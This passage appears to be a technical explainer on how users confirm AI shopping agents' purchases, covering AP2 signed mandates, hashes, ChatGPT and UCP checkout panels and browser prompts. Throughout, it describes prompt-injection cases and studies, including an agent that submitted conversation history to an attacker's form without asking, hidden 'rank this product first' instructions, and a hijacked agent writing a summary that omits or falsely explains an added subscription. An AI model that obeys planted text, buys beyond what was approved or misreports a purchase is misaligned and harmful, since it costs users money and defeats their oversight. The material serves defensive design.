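# Confirming an AI agent's purchases on screens the agent does not control

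## How an agent's purchase is approved, and how the approval can go wrong

A shopping agent is an AI system that finds products, fills a cart and pays on a user's behalf. Usually, the user sees the purchase on a screen and approves or refuses it before the payment goes through. Any screen or device used for this is a confirmation surface. It can be a message in the chat with the agent, a panel that the chat platform draws, a wallet's payment sheet, a prompt from the browser or operating system, or the bank's app. Approval in the bank's app is an example of out-of-band confirmation, which is approval over a separate channel from the one where the user and the agent arranged the purchase.

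Today's payment systems assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website, and an agent breaks that assumption, according to the documentation of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's open standard for purchases by agents. On an ordinary shopping site, the same merchant provides the page the shopper reads and the cart the shopper pays for. An agent puts a language model between the two. If that model also writes the summary that the user approves, the summary can describe the purchase the user asked for while the user pays for a different one. Most designs address this with a trusted surface, a confirmation screen that is run by deterministic software and whose content the shopping agent cannot write or alter.

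### From request to charge

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy an $80 coffee grinder from a shop the user knows, the merchant. A wallet stores the user's cards and releases card details for a payment. The merchant's payment processor turns the sale into a payment request, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries that request to the issuer, the bank that gave the user the card and decides whether to approve the charge. The payee, the business that receives the money, is normally the merchant, but on a marketplace it may be a seller whose name the user never noticed.

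AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives a detailed order of events for a purchase that the user approves on the spot. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorised. (A closed mandate covers one finished cart. An open mandate covers any cart that meets stated rules, so that the agent can buy while the user is away.) With the card network and issuer added at the end, the grinder purchase runs like this:

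1. The agent fills a cart with the merchant. The merchant signs the finished checkout, with its line items (each a description, a quantity and a price), and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent assembles the content of two mandates, one for what the user is buying and one for the payment, and passes both to a trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the user. If the user approves, the agent gets the signed mandates back.
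4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment credential, such as a substitute card number.
5. The agent gives the merchant that credential and the checkout mandate. The merchant compares the mandate with the checkout it created and starts the payment through its processor.
6. The processor's request travels over the card network to the issuer, which approves or declines.

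The agent carries nearly every message in this sequence, so AP2 treats it as a potential attacker and requires tamper-evident messages wherever a language model handles one end of an exchange. The trusted surface must not contain a language model. However, one company may play several or all of these roles, so the same company can provide both the agent and the trusted surface.

The merchant has every line item, but the issuer usually receives an amount and the merchant's name without a list of goods, which limits what a bank's app can show.

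### Hijacked, deceived and mistaken agents

Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI system reads, such as a product page, that changes what the system does. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) why language models are vulnerable to it. A model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model marks the request as an instruction and the page as data. Databases had a similar flaw, which programmers fixed by passing data in a form that the database never executes. Language models have no equivalent fix, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the flaw.

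In *direct* injection, the user types the malicious text. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on AP2, defines *indirect* injection as malicious text contained in outside content, such as documents or messages from other agents. Shopping agents mostly face indirect injection because their work is reading what strangers have written. Anthropic considers every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script a possible carrier of malicious text.

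The browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack in 2026, described in its *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*. Brave's researchers asked Mozilla's Tabstack, a cloud service through which agents use the web, to summarise a page that contained different instructions in invisible text. The agent went to a form on the researchers' site, pasted in the conversation history and submitted it without asking the user anything, and it never wrote the summary. Mozilla has since fixed the flaw.

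In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 3,168 attacks on two browser agents in a working replica of an online store. The indirect attacks used only what an ordinary reviewer or seller controls, namely reviews, ratings and product information. They succeeded in 42 to 69 percent of runs, depending on the agent and the model inside it. When attacks targeted the user, for instance through an unwanted purchase or a tampered order, about half succeeded, but fewer than 19 percent of runs noticeably disrupted the user's task. The item the user asked for may therefore well arrive after a successful attack, and its arrival is weak evidence that the agent did nothing else.

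Those agents ran on two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues suggest treating their attack success rates as a lower bound for more capable agents, since some attacks failed only because the agent got lost before it reached the planted text. But the best models since then have been harder to hijack. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test, and on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside injection benchmark. Hijacking by a web page is probably now rare for agents that run on such models. It still matters at scale, because an attacker can use one message against every agent that reads it, and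 many agents run on weaker models.

Resistance to injection also doesn't protect an agent that obeys its user but works from false information. Such an agent is *deceived*, rather than *hijacked* like the one in Brave's test. In 2025 the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart site and told Perplexity's Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch there. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Comet completed the purchase and handed over the payment details, despite an odd logo and web address. The site needed no hidden instruction, and iTnews's *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports Guardio's prompt-injection test separately from its fake-shop and phishing tests. The problem has continued after that browser version. Just before Black Friday, CBS News reported in *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake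 online store* (2026) that agents often fail to tell AI-made copies of real stores from the originals.

A *mistaken* agent makes errors without an attacker's involvement. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained in late 2025 that agents often show wrong prices and delivery estimates (Fortune, 2025). He was talking about competitors' products, but AP2 also lists agent error and "hallucination" among the problems to solve in agent payments.

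A confirmation screen that takes its facts from the merchant can expose a false summary, whether a hijacked agent wrote it by following planted instructions or a mistaken agent wrote it by accident. But a deceived agent may accurately report what a fraudulent shop told it, and a screen that takes its facts from that shop will show the same false information.

### Hashes, signatures and passkeys

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. AP2 puts the hash of the merchant's checkout into the closed checkout mandate and binds the payment mandate to the same checkout, so if the price in the cart changes from $80 to $120, the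 hashes no longer match. But a hash does not hide data that is easy to guess. Someone who has the hash can run likely carts through the function until one matches, and AP2 guards against this by requiring a merchant signature that contains a random element.

To create a digital signature, software combines the data (in practice, its hash) with a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone can then use the linked public key, which is not secret, to check that the private key's holder signed exactly this data. The check does not show whether the data is true, so a merchant can sign a misleading product description. Nor does it show whether a user read a cart before signing it. *Whispers of Wealth* argues that signed mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the agent's reasoning that led to it, so a hijacked agent can produce a valid transaction that the user does not want.

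A passkey is a key pair that a person uses to log in or approve something without a password. The private key is stored on the user's device or in a synchronised password manager. The website sends a random challenge, the user unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. Each passkey works only with the web domain that created it, so a look-alike site cannot use it. An ordinary passkey signature shows that someone able to unlock the key approved a request from that domain, but not that the person saw a price or payee. To provide that evidence, the payment system has to show the price and payee on a screen and include them in the data that the device signs.

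### Four wrong purchases

The coffee grinder purchase can go wrong in four ways, which place different demands on a confirmation surface. In each case, the user asked for the $80 grinder from the known shop.

| Test case | What happens | Charge | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden item | The cart also holds a coffee-bean subscription at $15 a month | $95 today, then $15 a month | The full list of line items, with the recurring terms |
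| Swapped payee | Item and price are right, but a look-alike seller gets the money | $80 | The payee's verified identity |
| Changed cart | The user approves $80 and the cart changes afterwards | $120 | A comparison of the approved purchase with the charge |
| Steered choice | A false claim that the $80 model is discontinued leads the agent to recommend a $120 one, which the screen then shows truthfully | $120 | Facts about the grinder the user did not buy |

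A hidden item can get into the cart through an ordinary page of discount codes. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has sketched a fraud in which an agent looking for coupons reads hidden text on a deals site, and the text corrupts the cart. A display with only a total would give the user a hint, since it would show $95 instead of $80. But tax and delivery also raise totals, and the later $15 payments would not appear in any total.

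A user can't detect a swapped payee from the total. Guardio's fake Walmart store is close to this case. Showing the payee's name on the screen may not help either if the seller chose the name.

If the cart changes after the user approves it, even an accurate display cannot reveal the change on its own, because the screen was correct when the user looked at it. To catch the change, software must later compare what the user approved with what the merchant is charging.

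Steered choice is the difficult case because every fact on the screen is true and the user does approve a $120 grinder. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker promoting a product does best in this situation. Attacks promoting an item from the category the user was already shopping in succeeded in 71 percent of runs with one agent and 79 percent with the other, against about 30 percent for an item from a different category. In a small additional test, they changed only the photograph of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi, adding false promotional claims to it. The agents then chose that pack 77 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. With a low customer rating next to the picture, they chose it 23 percent of the time, still more than double the original rate.

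### Three questions for any surface

Untrustworthy screens were a computer security problem long before AI agents. On a shared computer of the 1970s or 1980s, a malicious program could display a perfect copy of the login screen and collect passwords. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983) required systems in its higher security classes to have a "trusted path", a direct connection between the person at the terminal and the security core of the system. Only the person or that core can open the connection, and other software cannot imitate it. The Ctrl+Alt+Delete keystroke before a Windows login is a later example.

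With digital signatures, a person may also read one document while the computer signs another. In a 1998 paper, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the Danish company Cryptomathic called the goal "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the text on the signer's screen must be authentic, and the signer must be able to sign only if nobody has tampered with it. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues objected in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (2005) that the slogan is wrong if taken literally, because people see only one of several possible representations of the bits they sign. For example, a payment screen that includes the bean subscription in a line reading "2 items" represents the signed cart accurately, but the user still misses the subscription.

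Applied to the grinder, these ideas come down to three questions.

A trusted path lets the user know which software is on the other end, but doesn't guarantee that the software's information is right. According to AP2's *Glossary*, the shopping agent creates the mandate content that the trusted surface displays. If the agent omits a subscription, the user sees an official-looking display of an incomplete cart unless other software checks the content against the merchant's checkout. That check doesn't catch a swapped payee, because the look-alike seller is the merchant supplying the checkout data. The seller's name has to come from a party that has verified who the seller is.

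One question is who draws the facts on the screen. Correct facts don't help if the agent can change them before they are displayed, cover them up or convincingly imitate the screen. This question also covers the choice of what to show and what to collapse, as well as the objection of Lioy and colleagues.

*What ties them to the charge?* The screen and the payment are separate data. They are guaranteed to match only if a mechanism, such as a hash inside a signed mandate, links them and someone refuses the payment when they differ. Whether a changed cart can be charged depends only on these two safeguards.

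A summary that the agent types into the chat is a poor basis for approving a purchase, because the agent chooses the facts and writes the words, and the charge goes through even if it doesn't match the summary.

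## Confirmation inside the chat: text the model writes and panels the platform draws

The simplest confirmation is a sentence in the conversation, such as "I found the grinder for $80. Shall I buy it?" It needs no extra software, and the user can answer in one word. A chat platform can instead draw a panel in the conversation that lists the goods and the total and includes a button. Both can show the same words, so the important difference is how those words reached the screen.

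### How a model writes "Shall I buy this?"

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given its context, and the software picks one. The context is all the text the model receives as input: the operator's instructions, the user's request, the product pages it has read, the replies from shops and the conversation so far.

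The agent's actions come from the same process. To put the grinder in a cart, the model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a function and gives its arguments. Ordinary software recognises the format and runs the function. The model therefore writes both the tool call that fills the cart and the sentence that describes the cart, using the same context. It writes "$80" in that sentence because that is the likely continuation, not because software looked up the price in the cart and inserted it. The sentence is usually right because models are good at copying figures from their context.

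Suppose someone plants text in a review of the grinder, claiming that the warranty requires a bean subscription, that the customer has already agreed to it, and that there is no need to mention it again. If the model acts on this text, it writes tool calls for both the grinder and the beans, then writes a confirmation request that mentions only the grinder. The planted text is still in the context when the model writes the summary, so the summary is likely to be incomplete too. Similarly, if the model misreads the delivery charge, the summary will probably repeat the error. Asking the model "Are you sure?" mostly produces another passage from the same context.

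The user's answer is also only text. A "yes" enters the context as a message with no amount, payee or list of goods, and the model determines which tool call comes next. If an agent asks before buying only because its instructions tell it to, planted text might override those instructions and cause it to buy without asking.

Chrome's developer guidance (2026) separates deterministic safeguards, which work the same way every time, from probabilistic ones, which depend on a model's judgement. It puts user confirmation in the deterministic group. That is fair if software outside the model blocks the purchase until the user responds, but confirmation is probabilistic if the agent is merely instructed to ask. The guidance also includes a "critic", a second model that compares a planned tool call with the user's request, typically without seeing the web pages that may have tricked the agent. If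 the user asked for a grinder, the critic would probably flag a tool call for a bean subscription. But it is still a model, and it checks the action, so a false summary of a permitted action could get past it.

### What the red-team study measured

*Whispers of Wealth* tested the stage at which a model decides what goes into AP2's signed mandates. The paper used a working purchase system with four agents, one each for shopping, the merchant, the payment processor and the user's stored credentials. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every trial used the same request for a new pair of outdoor basketball shoes.

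In ten trials without an attack, the system never ranked an irrelevant product first. In ten more, a product description contained hidden instructions such as "always rank this product first", and the system ranked that product first every time. Six of those rankings clearly went against the user's preferences, for instance on brand. In the other four, the product fitted the request well enough that it might have been a reasonable answer anyway. Fragments of the hidden instruction appeared in the agent's output once, which could have warned an attentive user.

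Ten further trials tested direct injection by a malicious user seeking other customers' data. The system exposed the data in two trials and made a partial attempt to fetch it in three more. In a typical failure, it accepted an identity that the attacker had typed in and retrieved the matching data without checking again. This is more a privacy failure than a confirmation failure, but it is relevant here because a model made a decision that ordinary code should have made.

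The samples are small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 69 to 100 percent for ten successes in ten trials, and about 3 to 56 percent for two in ten. The study also used only one model, one shopping request, synthetic data and handwritten attacks, and the best models have since become much harder to hijack.

For confirmation, what the study measured matters more than its sample size. It scored whether the planted product came first, not whether the agent then described the purchase falsely. A user who wanted a particular brand would have seen the wrong brand in an honest summary. The results are good evidence that text in a product listing can steer a choice, but only indirect evidence that an agent will conceal a hidden item. A direct test would compare the final cart with the agent's last message before payment and count the runs in which they disagree. Wang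 and colleagues' finding that successful attacks seldom disrupted the user's task is also indirect evidence of concealment, because a task can go smoothly without the agent giving a false report.

Security researchers have made approval dialogs misleading by influencing the text an agent writes into them. PayPal advises people who shop in AI chats to complete purchases only through verified PayPal flows and to avoid entering payment details into "generic text responses".

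### Where a panel gets its facts

A platform-drawn panel is part of the chat application, like the menu or the send button. Ordinary code puts values into a fixed layout. In a well-designed version, the grinder purchase goes like this:

1. The model calls a checkout tool with the grinder's product number and a quantity.
2. The platform sends both to the merchant's server.
3. The merchant's server looks up the price, adds tax and delivery, and returns the finished cart.
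4. The platform's code copies the fields of that cart into the panel.
5. The user presses the button, and the application responds to the press directly, without asking the model what the user meant.
6. The platform's code tells the merchant to complete this checkout and sends a payment token, a substitute for the card number.

The model acts only in step 1. It can request the wrong product, and a hijacked model can also request the beans, but the merchant's reply will list them. The model can't write the price.

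Now suppose the developer instead builds step 4 by giving the model a display function, which the model calls as `show_purchase(item="Coffee grinder", total="$80")`. The platform draws the same box with the same button, but the model has written every value in it. This panel is equivalent to the typed summary but looks more official, and the user cannot tell it apart from the earlier panel by looking.

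The field-provenance test checks which program could last have changed each field on the screen. A field passes if it reaches the screen from the merchant's server, or from the platform's own records, without the model being able to alter it. The test has to cover each field separately because a panel can mix fields that pass with fields that fail. For example, a panel might show the merchant's true total of $95 under a title the model wrote, "Coffee grinder with delivery", which would make the $15 look like a delivery charge.

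A field can also pass if its data goes through the agent, as long as the panel checks a signature before drawing it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for selling through AI platforms, has an optional link to AP2 that includes this check. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the merchant signs the checkout and the platform must verify the signature before showing the checkout to the user, which exposes any edit made after signing. An agent could still supply a different checkout that the merchant signed, but the panel would show that checkout accurately. AP2's trusted surface shows content that the agent assembled, so it needs this kind of check to pass.

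### ChatGPT's checkout since 2025

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe built the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for Instant Checkout, a way to buy inside ChatGPT. According to CX Network, a confirmation step in the original version asked users to approve the merchant, product, amount and payment method. In OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the merchant supplies the figures. ChatGPT sends the merchant item numbers and quantities, and the merchant's server must return the full state of the cart, including line items, taxes, discounts, delivery options, totals and any messages for the customer. The Agentic Commerce Protocol site says this full reply lets agents draw the interface "without guessing". In one of OpenAI's examples, the user switches to express delivery, the merchant recalculates, and the total rises from $4.30 to $8.30. ChatGPT completes the session after the user clicks "Buy".

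The amounts pass the field-provenance test if ChatGPT's code copies them into the panel, as designed. In the specification's examples, each line has an item number, a quantity and amounts, but no product name, so a panel that displays "Coffee grinder" must get the name from elsewhere. The name passes if it comes from the product catalogue that the merchant gave OpenAI, and fails if the model supplies it.

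OpenAI has moved away from Instant Checkout as its main route to a purchase. Its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), published in March, said the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts. Customers of shops on Shopify, an online store platform, would pay on the merchant's site in a browser inside the app. Walmart launched an app within ChatGPT, with its own accounts and payments. Other retailers adopted in-chat checkout, and Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) described Gap's move as an early test. OpenAI's specification still offers Instant Checkout to approved partners, and the protocol has been updated since the change. The latest ACP version in Stripe's documentation is from 17 April 2026.

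OpenAI's current documentation covers plugins, small applications that run inside ChatGPT. They communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A plugin can return an interactive component, a piece of web page that appears in the conversation, and merchants can use one to show a cart. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* recommends that the component then send the buyer to the merchant's own site, which is the only generally available method new sellers can rely on. A component can also show cards the customer has saved with the merchant and take the confirmation itself. In that case, the merchant draws the confirmation screen inside the chat, and its server charges the saved card.

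ChatGPT also has a payment sheet, but only in a private beta for selected marketplaces. The plugin's server returns the line items and totals as structured data. The component displays them, and its code passes them to ChatGPT, which opens the sheet with the amount and the payment methods. When the user presses the pay button, ChatGPT sends a token to the plugin's server, which takes the payment. A model may start this process by calling the plugin, but it doesn't have to write any of the values the sheet receives.

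ChatGPT adds the merchant's name and logo itself, so a plugin can't display another shop's name by putting it in the checkout data. The seller has more control over the list of goods. In OpenAI's outline of the flow, the plugin's component shows the line items for the user to confirm, while the sheet shows the amount to charge. If the component hides the bean subscription in a collapsed section, the unexpected $95 charge may be the only sign of it that the user sees.

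### ChatGPT Wallet and ordinary websites

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a different product for agents that buy on the wider web. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the real card details. It is available first to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers, through OpenAI's "dots" agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a payment token, with its own number, security code and expiry date, only after the user approves.

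The order of events is good because an agent can't pay through the wallet without a token. But the check on the user's face doesn't establish where the items and the total came from. OpenAI designed the wallet to work with businesses' existing systems, and a shop that has only an ordinary website may not send ChatGPT a structured cart. The review screen would then need another source. Code could extract the total from the checkout page, which would pass the field-provenance test as long as the model can't choose or edit the result. The agent could also read the page and fill in the fields itself, which would fail the test even though the user would see the same screen and confirm in the same way. Constantin's description of the screen fits either method.

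### The merchant's own page inside the chat

Platforms can avoid copying the merchant's information by showing the user the merchant's checkout page. UCP's *Checkout Capability* requires the user to finalise the purchase through a trusted interface unless the AP2 extension is in use. Agentic Portal's copy of the specification adds that an agent may fill the cart or choose the delivery address, but must then hand the session to a "trusted and deterministic UI" so the user can review and place the order.

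Agents usually hand a purchase over to the buyer through a web address. When an agent starts a purchase through Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, a set of MCP tools for buying from Shopify merchants, the reply includes an address where the buyer can continue. The merchant's server prepares the page at that address and the model writes none of it, but the address itself needs protection. If the chat application opens the address directly from the merchant's reply, the user arrives at the right checkout. If the model types the link into a message, planted text may get it to type a different one, and the user may end up paying on a look-alike site. It is safer to build the link in ordinary code from the address in the checkout reply, as the sample code in Shopify's *Embedded Checkout Protocol* does.

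Merchants can require the hand-off so that the buyer reviews the order, even when the checkout is otherwise complete. UCP gives high-value orders and first purchases as examples. *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a developer's post on Shopify's forum, describes a similar refusal. The developer's request had all the necessary data and passed validation, but Shopify refused to complete the order by that route and directed the buyer to the merchant's storefront.

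The page can also appear inside the chat. In the embedded form of UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the chat application shows the merchant's checkout in a frame. The merchant draws the cart and resends the full checkout to the application whenever the line items or totals change. The application can request to handle the delivery address, the choice of card and the payment credential itself, and the merchant decides which to allow.

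If the application handles the credential, the merchant's page has to request it when the buyer submits the payment. The application must then show its own trusted payment screen and may not release a token silently. UCP includes this rule because a malicious merchant page could otherwise request payment without any action by the user. The merchant's page, in turn, spares the user from relying on the agent's summary. The request also contains the line items and totals, and UCP lets the application decide whether to show them again on its own screen.

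Embedding a page in the chat can make a swapped payee harder to notice. A framed page has no address bar of its own, so the user depends on the chat application to show whose page it is.

UCP also has rules that help when an agent makes a mistake. In one of its examples, a supplier sells loose fasteners by the kilogram, and an agent with outdated data orders 2.75 pounds. The supplier may not quietly treat the order as 2.75 kilograms. It can convert the order to 1.25 kilograms and attach a warning, or reject it and name the right unit. The platform also may not replace the merchant's line total with its own calculation. These rules keep the merchant's figures intact on the way to the screen, but the warning helps the user only if the platform displays it.

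UCP is in commercial use. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration* lists Google as the first live platform at general availability, and Shopify's instructions for embedded checkout follow the UCP version of 25 August 2026.

### Purchase prompts in browsers with built-in agents

A browser agent often has none of this structure. It visits an ordinary shop, fills in the forms and finds a button labelled "Place order". The browser can then stop and ask the user to confirm.

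The browser's own code can read the page's web domain, so a prompt can show it reliably. The price and the list of goods are harder because they appear as text in different places in each shop's layout. To show "Coffee grinder, $80" in its prompt, the browser may need the model to find those details, in which case only the domain passes the field-provenance test. It would be safer to pause the agent, show the merchant's checkout page with the address bar visible, and let the user press the button.

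WebMCP is a proposed way for websites to offer functions directly to browser agents. A shop could provide an ordering function that takes a product number and a quantity, and the model would fill in both. If the confirmation prompt displays the exact arguments that the browser will send, the model cannot show a quantity of one and order two. It could do that with a display function, whose arguments only describe an order made elsewhere. The benefit is limited, though, because a product number means little to a shopper and the call may not contain a price.

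A shop may also be able to influence whether the prompt appears. Chrome advises developers to assume that a website's function changes something unless its description or a "read-only" label clearly indicates otherwise. The website writes both the description and the label, so a fraudulent shop could label its ordering function read-only, and an agent that relied on the label might place the order without asking. Chrome also warns that function names and descriptions can contain hidden instructions, so a browser that copies them into its prompt gives the shop some control over what the user reads. The browser should have its own rule for when to ask the user about a purchase, and neither the shop nor the model should be able to switch it off.

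### The four test cases in the chat

The table compares text the model writes, a panel whose fields the model fills, and a panel or page whose facts come straight from the merchant's server.

| Test case | Model-written text | Panel filled by the model | Panel or page filled by the merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden item | Missed if the agent leaves it out | Missed if the agent leaves it out | Exposed if every line and its recurring terms are visible |
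| Swapped payee | Missed if the agent believes or repeats the false name | Missed for the same reason | Exposed only if the platform identifies the seller independently |
| Changed cart | Missed | Missed | Missed if the change comes after approval |
| Steered choice | The user may see $120, with the false reason for it | The user may see $120 | The user sees $120, but nothing corrects the false reason |

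The merchant's data helps most with the hidden item, but the panel also needs to show that the bean subscription is charged every month. In the sample carts in both OpenAI documents, a line has amounts for the price, discount and tax, but no separate field for a monthly charge. A merchant following them would have to put "$15 every month" in a name, description or message. Otherwise the panel would correctly show a bag of beans for $15 but omit the monthly commitment.

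A hijacked agent could also mislead the user about a panel it cannot change. It might write above the panel, "The extra $15 is a refundable deposit." The user could believe this false explanation even if every field in the panel passes the field-provenance test. Platforms could reduce this risk by blocking new messages from the agent while the panel is open and by showing the panel apart from the conversation.

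ChatGPT itself adds the merchant's name, which helps guard against a swapped payee. Restricting in-chat payments to approved partners also helps. Both measures work better the more carefully the platform checks sellers before admitting them.

If the cart changes, a written "yes" is the weakest form of approval, because the agent can interpret it as covering whatever it buys next. A button that completes one particular checkout session limits the approval to that session, but if the merchant can still change the session's contents, something has to reject the new amount. CX Network reports that Instant Checkout's payment tokens were tied to a merchant and a purchase amount, which is a safeguard in the payment rather than the panel.

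The steered choice gets through all three, although the higher price may make the user ask why the agent didn't pick the $80 grinder.

### When one company owns the agent and the panel

OpenAI runs both the agent in ChatGPT and the payment sheet that is supposed to check it, so the check may not be very independent. A bank, or a separate company that makes the browser, would at least have its own staff, systems and reasons to notice a bad purchase.

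The usual reply is that prompt injection hijacks the model, not the rest of the company's software. Planted text has no effect on code that copies a total from a merchant's response to the screen, because that code never treats the text as an instruction. AP2's rule against language models in the trusted surface relies on this separation. UCP likewise allows a platform to sign on the user's behalf if the user consented through a deterministic channel.

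This reply seems right for hijacked and mistaken agents, provided the fields bypass the model. A second company's screen would add little if it displayed a summary from the same agent. A panel from the agent's maker that shows the merchant's line items is better protection than an outside panel that shows the agent's account of them.

The objection is stronger when the concern is the platform's own conduct. The platform decides which sellers appear, which fields the panel shows and how prominent the total is. If it earns a share of each sale, it has a reason to make approval easy and discourage second thoughts. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, according to the CNBC reporting that Constantin cites. In a dispute, the platform's records may also be the main evidence of what the user saw.

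Ordinary product decisions can also erode the separation. A designer might replace a merchant's long product title with a shorter one that the model writes, or add a friendly explanation beside the total. Those fields would then fail the test, though the panel would look much the same to the user. The merchant might never find out, because it can check the order and payment against its own cart but doesn't see the screen where the user approved them.

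## Tying the displayed purchase to the charge

AP2 turns the user's approval into signed data, so companies that never see the screen can compare the approval with the order and the payment. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026. Its *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that the alliance, an industry association for open standards, would take over the protocol. According to the alliance, a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now writing payment specifications based partly on AP2. Details may therefore still change.

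### One order, one hash, two mandates

When the agent checks out with the $80 grinder in the cart, the merchant's server writes out the finished order and signs it. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the signed order has an order number, the merchant's name and website, the title, price and quantity of each item, the total, and the delivery and return policies. Below, C80 is the grinder order and H80 is its hash.

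Changing even the order of the fields would change the hash. Several companies may store and forward a mandate, and someone may need to check it months later, so UCP prescribes a single way to write out the data. The merchant's signature covers the whole checkout except a section reserved for AP2.

Next, the agent assembles the content of two closed mandates. Under AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the checkout mandate contains the signed order C80 and the hash H80. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the payment mandate contains the payee, the amount (8000 cents), the card and the same hash, which ties the payment to this order only.

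Once the user approves this content, perhaps with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs both mandates and returns them to the agent, as in AP2's *Flow Examples*. The agent passes them from one company to the next but can't alter them without being detected, because it has neither the merchant's key nor the key used to sign the mandates.

### Where the $120 cart fails

Suppose a hijacked agent now replaces the grinder in the cart with a $120 model. The merchant's server signs a new order, C120, with a different hash, H120. The agent still has only the mandates for H80.

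It can send the payment mandate to the wallet, which AP2 calls the credential provider. The wallet verifies the signature and issues a payment token for $80. It doesn't detect the new cart because it receives a hash of the order, not the order itself.

The purchase fails at the merchant. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the merchant to compare the hash in the checkout mandate with the hash of its latest signed order. H80 doesn't match H120, so the merchant refuses the purchase before contacting its payment processor. UCP has an error code for a mandate that belongs to a different checkout, and also calls for the merchant to compare the order's identifier, totals and line items with the current session. To buy the $120 grinder, the agent would have to return to the trusted surface with C120, where the user would see the new price.

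The agent's other options fail too. If it edits the price inside C80, the merchant's signature no longer matches. If it raises the amount in the payment mandate to $120, the mandate's signature no longer matches, and the wallet must reject the mandate.

A dishonest merchant is harder to stop, because the merchant makes the comparison that catches a changed cart. The merchant could skip this comparison and request $120 on an $80 approval. The signed payment mandate would still have the right amount, and AP2 requires the payment processor to check that the payment credential belongs to this checkout. But AP2 also lets a merchant act as its own processor. It is therefore safest for the wallet or card network to build the limit into the token, so that a charge above $80 fails whatever the merchant does. AP2 requires the credential to have an appropriate scope but does not specify the method.

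### Why no language model may run the screen

AP2 assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, but it still lets merchants, wallets and payment processors use a language model to handle their messages, as long as deterministic code checks the mandates. The trusted surface is the only role that may not use a model at all, even by passing processing to one. Deterministic code must handle all the surface's inputs and outputs and verify that they are authentic and correct.

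The rule is stricter here because this screen turns unsigned data into an authorisation. If planted text could change its wording, a user might approve the wrong purchase, and every later check would still pass because the signatures and hashes would be valid.

AP2's documentation mentions several kinds of software that can meet the requirement: a deterministic part of the shopping agent's own application, a separate wallet, a bank's app, a browser and a mobile platform. It also describes a simpler option for when the user is present. The merchant and the trusted surface can often communicate directly, as in an ordinary online checkout, and standard web security is then enough. This option seems better for many purchases because the agent doesn't assemble what the user approves. The mandates are more useful when the agent has to carry the messages or when the companies want a signed record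 in case of a dispute.

A screen can be inaccurate even when no language model drives it. Ordinary code can read the wrong field or cut off the last line of a cart, and it will do so every time. In *Beyond the Mandate*, their analysis of AP2, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) at Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit assume that no language model drives the surface. They still treat faithful display as a security requirement that an implementation can violate.

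### Whose key signs for the user

Merchants and wallets can check a signature only if they know whose key made it and have a reason to trust that key. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements.

A *user credential* is a digital credential that an organisation such as a bank or card network issues in advance. The trusted surface, for instance a wallet on the user's phone, holds the credential and its private key. When the user approves the grinder, the wallet signs the mandates with that key. One credential works with many agents, and the merchant doesn't need to know anything about the company behind the agent. But the merchant must trust the issuer, which in effect guarantees that the wallet signs only after the user has consented.

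With a *trusted agent provider*, the company that supplies the agent holds the key. Its application shows the purchase through ordinary code, the user approves, and the company's server signs. This is easier to set up because nobody has to issue the user a credential first. However, every merchant and wallet must decide which agent companies to trust, and the signature is that company's statement that the user agreed. AP2 requires the company to keep the agent away from the signing key and prevent it from using the key without the trusted surface. If a hijacked agent could call the signing server directly, it could produce valid mandates for purchases the user never saw.

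A company can combine the arrangements by both supplying an agent and issuing credentials. AP2 also mentions using a passkey or a key protected by the device's hardware. The user credential protects better against a failure at the agent's maker, provided the wallet is really separate. If one company supplies the agent, the wallet and the credential, the merchant still relies on that company alone for evidence of consent.

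### The merchant sees the items and the payment side sees the total

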